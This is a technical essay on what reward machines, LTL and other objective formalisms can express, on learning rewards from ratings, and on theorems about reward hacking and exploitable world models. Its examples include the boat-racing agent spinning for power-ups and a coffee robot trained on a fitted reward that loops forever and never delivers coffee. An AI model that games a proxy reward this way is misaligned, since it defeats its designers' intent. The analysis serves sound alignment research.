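Suppose a rover is one step from its base. At each step it drives there with probability p and otherwise waits. The LTL goal "eventually base" is satisfied with probability 1 for every p above 0 and with probability 0 for p = 0, so all positive values of p tie and rank above p = 0.

Suppose a discounted reward machine produced this ranking. Then every positive p would have the same value c, and p = 0 would have a lower value. But the value changes gradually with p. Rewards after step T add at most γᵀM/(1 − γ), where M is the largest reward, so they are negligible when T is large enough. Before step T there are finitely many possible histories, and a small change in p changes their probabilities only slightly. The value must therefore approach the value at p = 0 as p approaches 0. Since the value is c for every positive p, it must also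 be c at p = 0, which contradicts the ranking.

LTL can't replace a reward machine either. A deterministic policy in an environment without randomness produces one trajectory, and an LTL formula is either true or false for that trajectory. The formula can therefore sort such policies into only two ranks, while rewards of 0, 1 and 2 can put three policies in strict order.

Subramani and colleagues prove that reward machines, LTL, limit-average rewards, outer nonlinear rewards and regularised reinforcement learning can each produce a ranking that the other four can't. The table gives one limit of each.

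| Formalism | Score of a policy | A demand it can't meet |
|---|---|---|
| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with finite memory | All positive p tie above p = 0 |
| LTL | Probability that a formula is true | Three deterministic policies in strict order, without randomness |
| Limit-average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Prefer a policy for a bonus on the first step only |
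| Outer nonlinear reward | f(J) | The even mix of rock, paper and scissors is the only optimum |
| Regularised reinforcement learning | J minus a term for action probabilities | Both acceptable policies in the XOR task beat both unacceptable ones |

Outer nonlinear rewards fail on rock-paper-scissors because J is linear in the three probabilities, so some other mix has the same J as the even mix and therefore the same f(J). Regularisation fails on the XOR task because the regularisation term in each state depends only on the choice made in that state. The value is still a sum of one term per state, so the equation V₁₂ + V₂₁ = V₁₁ + V₂₂ still holds.

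### Which formalism should a designer use?

Subramani and colleagues conclude that no formalism is both dominantly expressive and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. They advise practitioners to learn several and choose one for each task. Proofs support the part about expressivity, but the part about optimisation is closer to an informed guess, because they only "suspect" that the most expressive formalisms are intractable in general and leave the trade-off to future work.

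The comparison covers only stationary policies, which can make a formalism look more capable than it is. Suppose a reward machine gives a reward of 1 if the agent plays a at the first step and b at the second. A stationary policy that plays a with probability p and b otherwise has value γp(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. But an agent that can see the machine's state will play a and then b every time. The designer has ranked the stationary policies correctly but still can't get the agent to randomise.

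Allowing history-dependent policies also changes how these ways of stating an objective compare. A reward machine that gives reward for repeating an action can distinguish a policy that tosses a coin once and repeats the result from one that tosses it at every step, but no function of the occupancy measure can.

The choice is easier for a designer who accepts the independence and continuity axioms. If only finitely many trajectories are possible, scores for whole trajectories are enough, and the designer only has to find a compact way to write them down. Subramani and colleagues wonder whether there is much to gain from going beyond such scores.

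### Learning a reward from ratings

People often find it easier to judge behaviour than to write a reward for it. Reward learning methods such as RLHF fit a reward model to people's ratings or comparisons. Paul Christiano and colleagues used this approach in 2017 to train a simulated robot to do backflips. Subramani and colleagues point out that many such models map a single transition to a number, so using them means assuming that the goal is Markovian.

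If people's judgements depend on history, the algorithm still returns a reward, but it can be badly wrong. Suppose people watch the robot in the coffee corridor and rate a run 1 if it delivers coffee and 0 otherwise. The model can reward entering the coffee cell and entering the office, and can add a constant to every run. With equally many runs of four kinds, the best fit by least squares gives 0.5 for the coffee cell, 0.5 for the office and a constant of −0.25:

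| Run | Rating | Model's total |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the hall | 0 | −0.25 |
| Fetch coffee, then wait | 0 | 0.25 |
| Go straight to the office | 0 | 0.25 |
| Fetch coffee and deliver it | 1 | 0.75 |

The model ranks the right run first, so a designer who checks only that will be satisfied. But with the constant omitted, a robot trained on these rewards with γ = 0.9 gets 0.905 for delivering coffee and 0.5/0.19 = 2.63 for moving between the hall and the coffee machine forever, so it never delivers any coffee. None of the rated runs visited the machine twice, so the designer could not have detected this problem from the ratings.

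More ratings of the same four runs don't help, because the model is always off by 0.25 on each run. Ratings of runs with repeated visits would lower the reward for coffee, but no Markovian reward defined on the robot's location makes delivery the robot's best plan.

In the XOR task, the model cannot learn to distinguish good runs from bad ones. If people rate a run 1 when its actions in the two states differ and 0 when they match, the best fit predicts 0.5 for every run, however many ratings there are.

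*Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) proposes dropping the Markovian assumption. In multiple instance learning, each label applies to a whole collection of items, and the algorithm must infer how the items produced it. Here the collection is a trajectory and the items are its steps. In the coffee example, a model with memory can fit all four ratings exactly by rewarding the office only after coffee.

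A designer can test whether the state is missing relevant history by fitting one model that scores single transitions and another that takes the whole sequence as input, then comparing their predictions on ratings used to train neither. If the second model predicts clearly better, the state probably leaves out something people care about. It will have no advantage if people are merely inconsistent. The test works only if the rated runs include cases where the past matters.

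Even a reward model that reads a language model's prompt and full answer can miss preferences about averages over many answers. If a designer wants half of all answers to be "heads", people can't convey this by comparing one "heads" with one "tails", since each is fine on its own. They would have to compare batches of answers.

Subramani and colleagues cite work on learning reward machines, LTL formulas and limit-average rewards from data. They call this work preliminary and argue that reward learning needs to cover more formalisms.

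### An expressible goal can still be written down wrongly

Even when some Markovian reward expresses the goal, the designer may write a different one. In a well-known example, an agent in a boat-racing game spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a proxy reward is safe to optimise in place of the true one.

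They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A tie under one reward doesn't count. A reward is trivial if all policies tie under it, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way.

The theorem assumes Markovian rewards and finitely many states and actions, with every state reachable by the agent. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over all stationary policies, they must be equivalent. So a proxy that can never mislead either gives every policy the same value or ranks policies exactly as the true reward does.

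The proof relies on J being linear in the occupancy measure. If a policy gives every action some probability, a small shift of its occupancy measure in any direction the environment allows gives the occupancy measure of another policy. If some direction raises the proxy's value and lowers the true value, the two policies form a hackable pair. If no direction does, and both values are non-trivial linear functions, they must be positive multiples of each other, apart from a constant, so they rank all policies identically.

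Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. The designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy reward gives 1, 1 and 0. If the robot must either clean a room or skip it, the proxy makes some policies tie that should differ, but it never reverses a true preference. If the robot can randomise, reversals become possible. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 on both rewards. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the better policy lower.

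The theorem still applies if a designer ignores policies that training is unlikely to produce, as long as the remaining set includes all small changes to some policy's action probabilities. The set of all nearly optimal policies and the set of all nearly deterministic ones both meet this condition.

For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues claim that every reward has a non-trivial, unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to it, as long as the set has at least two different occupancy measures. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this condition to require that the occupancy measures do not all lie on one line. The correction is needed because, in the two-action environment, a non-trivial reward can only rank the policies p = 0, p = 0.5 and p = 1 in increasing or decreasing order, so any two such rewards are either equivalent or opposite.

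A correct reward doesn't protect a designer from a wrong model of the environment. In the earlier rover example with γ = 0.99, the sure route was worth about 0.895 and the fast route 0.9, leaving out a factor they share. If the fast route succeeds 85% of the time but a simulator assumes 90%, the simulator ranks the two routes in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies. Even on a finite set of policies, a useful, unexploitable substitute isn't guaranteed to exist for a world model, as it is for a reward.

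### How worrying is the theorem?

A proxy is hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny and training would never find either policy. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It also counts behaviour with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. It doesn't matter if training for clean dishes misses this behaviour.

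Hackability also doesn't mean hacking will happen. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Alexander Pan and others with hand-written proxies, where optimising the proxy led to hacking in five of nine settings. Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a safe setting, then testing the policy before deployment. That seems sensible whether or not the strict definition is right.

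Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a stronger claim about very capable agents in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They argue that a designer would need to supply a prohibitive amount of information to make a fixed proxy safe. Their rewards apply to outcomes, which can be full records of everything the agent observes. The problem therefore comes from misspecifying the objective, and removing the Markovian restriction wouldn't avoid it.

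In their simplest case, an outcome is either safe or unsafe. Let q be the share of safe outcomes, v the required probability of a safe result, and α the chance that a given outcome is attainable at all. The proxy must then carry at least

(1/α) · [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward. The bracket measures how much the designer has to convey to pick out safe outcomes. The factor 1/α appears because the agent needs alternatives when an outcome is unattainable. With q = 0.001, v = 0.5 and α equal to one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues have far larger numbers in mind, with terabytes to describe each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes.

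The bound assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one is good gives no information about the others. This is a very strong assumption, because people can usually judge many futures of a power grid by whether the lights stay on. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but still treats the groups as independent. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound stays large because similar outcomes tend to be attainable together. But if a group is broad enough that a capable agent can nearly always reach it, 1/α is close to 1 and the bound is small.

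They also prove that, under mild conditions, even a proxy with little information can be somewhat useful if a strong enough KL penalty limits how far the agent optimises it. As another remedy, they suggest updating the reward during use.

### How much does an approximate reward cost?

When no Markovian reward expresses a goal, the designer can use one that approximates it. Skalse and Abate left open how much is lost by doing so.

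In a known environment, using a Markovian reward loses nothing at the optimum if the best policy is deterministic and stationary, because the reward can penalise every departure from that policy. If the best policy needs memory, the loss varies widely. In the earlier two-step example, a coin toss first gives the agent 0 or 10, and the agent then chooses once between a certain 4 and a gamble. With a square-root utility, the best policy scores 2.91. An agent that maximises the original rewards gambles after either result of the toss and scores 2.70. With a reward that makes it take the certain 4 after either result, the agent scores (√4 + √14)/2, or 2.87. In the coffee corridor, by contrast, an agent that follows a deterministic policy based only on its location never delivers coffee.

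A simple bound covers both cases. Let F(π) be how good a policy really is, and suppose a Markovian reward gives a value J(π) within ε of F(π) for every policy. Let π_J be the policy with the highest J and π_F the one with the highest F. Then

F(π_J) ≥ J(π_J) − ε ≥ J(π_F) − ε ≥ F(π_F) − 2ε.

So the agent loses at most 2ε. By the same argument, the reward never reverses the order of two policies whose true values differ by more than 2ε. Skalse and colleagues suggest a weaker definition of hacking that ignores small reversals, and the bound gives a condition under which a proxy avoids hacking in that sense.

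The loss therefore depends on how close the goal is to linear in the occupancy measure. If all returns lie between 100 and 121, a straight line stays within 0.006 of the square root, so maximising the expected return loses at most 0.012 in utility. If they lie between 0 and 20, as in the two-step example, the smallest ε is 0.56 and the bound is 1.12, although the actual loss was 0.21. For the entropy of two actions, the best linear approximation is a constant with an error of 0.35. The bound is 0.69, and an agent that always chooses action a loses exactly that much.

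The loss can be small even when the bound is large. "Eventually base" jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p is positive, while J changes gradually, so ε is at least 0.5 and the bound is useless. But a reward of 1 for arriving still makes the rover drive at once, which is optimal.

The bound also requires ε to cover every policy the agent might follow, and a designer can't check this in an unfamiliar environment. The bound doesn't help designers choose a reward before they know the environment.

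### Questions to ask before writing a reward

- **Does the best move depend on how the agent got here?** Look for two pasts that lead to the same state but call for different moves. The coffee task fails this test, and a larger state fixes it.
- **Could a random mix of two behaviours be better than both?** If so, no reward function can express the goal, however much memory it uses. A changing reward, separate constraints or a penalty on the policy may work.
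- **Does a limit apply to every run, or to the average?** A cap on average accidents lets good runs offset bad ones. A condition on each run can go into an ordinary reward once the state records what it needs.
- **How much delay is acceptable?** For "eventually" goals, no discounted reward machine with a constant γ works for all transition probabilities. A deadline is easier to express and to learn.
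- **Is the goal about what the agent could do?** The right reward then changes with the environment, so someone has to calculate it for each one or let the agent learn what is possible.
- **Which wrong policies might training produce?** Compare a few of them under the proxy by hand. The reward-hacking theorem implies that some pair will be out of order unless the proxy is exactly right, so the aim is to find the reversals that matter.
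- **What did the raters see?** A model of single transitions can't represent judgements about order, and comparisons of single runs can't convey a wish for variety across runs.
- **How large is the worst error?** The loss is at most twice that error. If nobody can estimate it, the designer has to test the trained policy directly.
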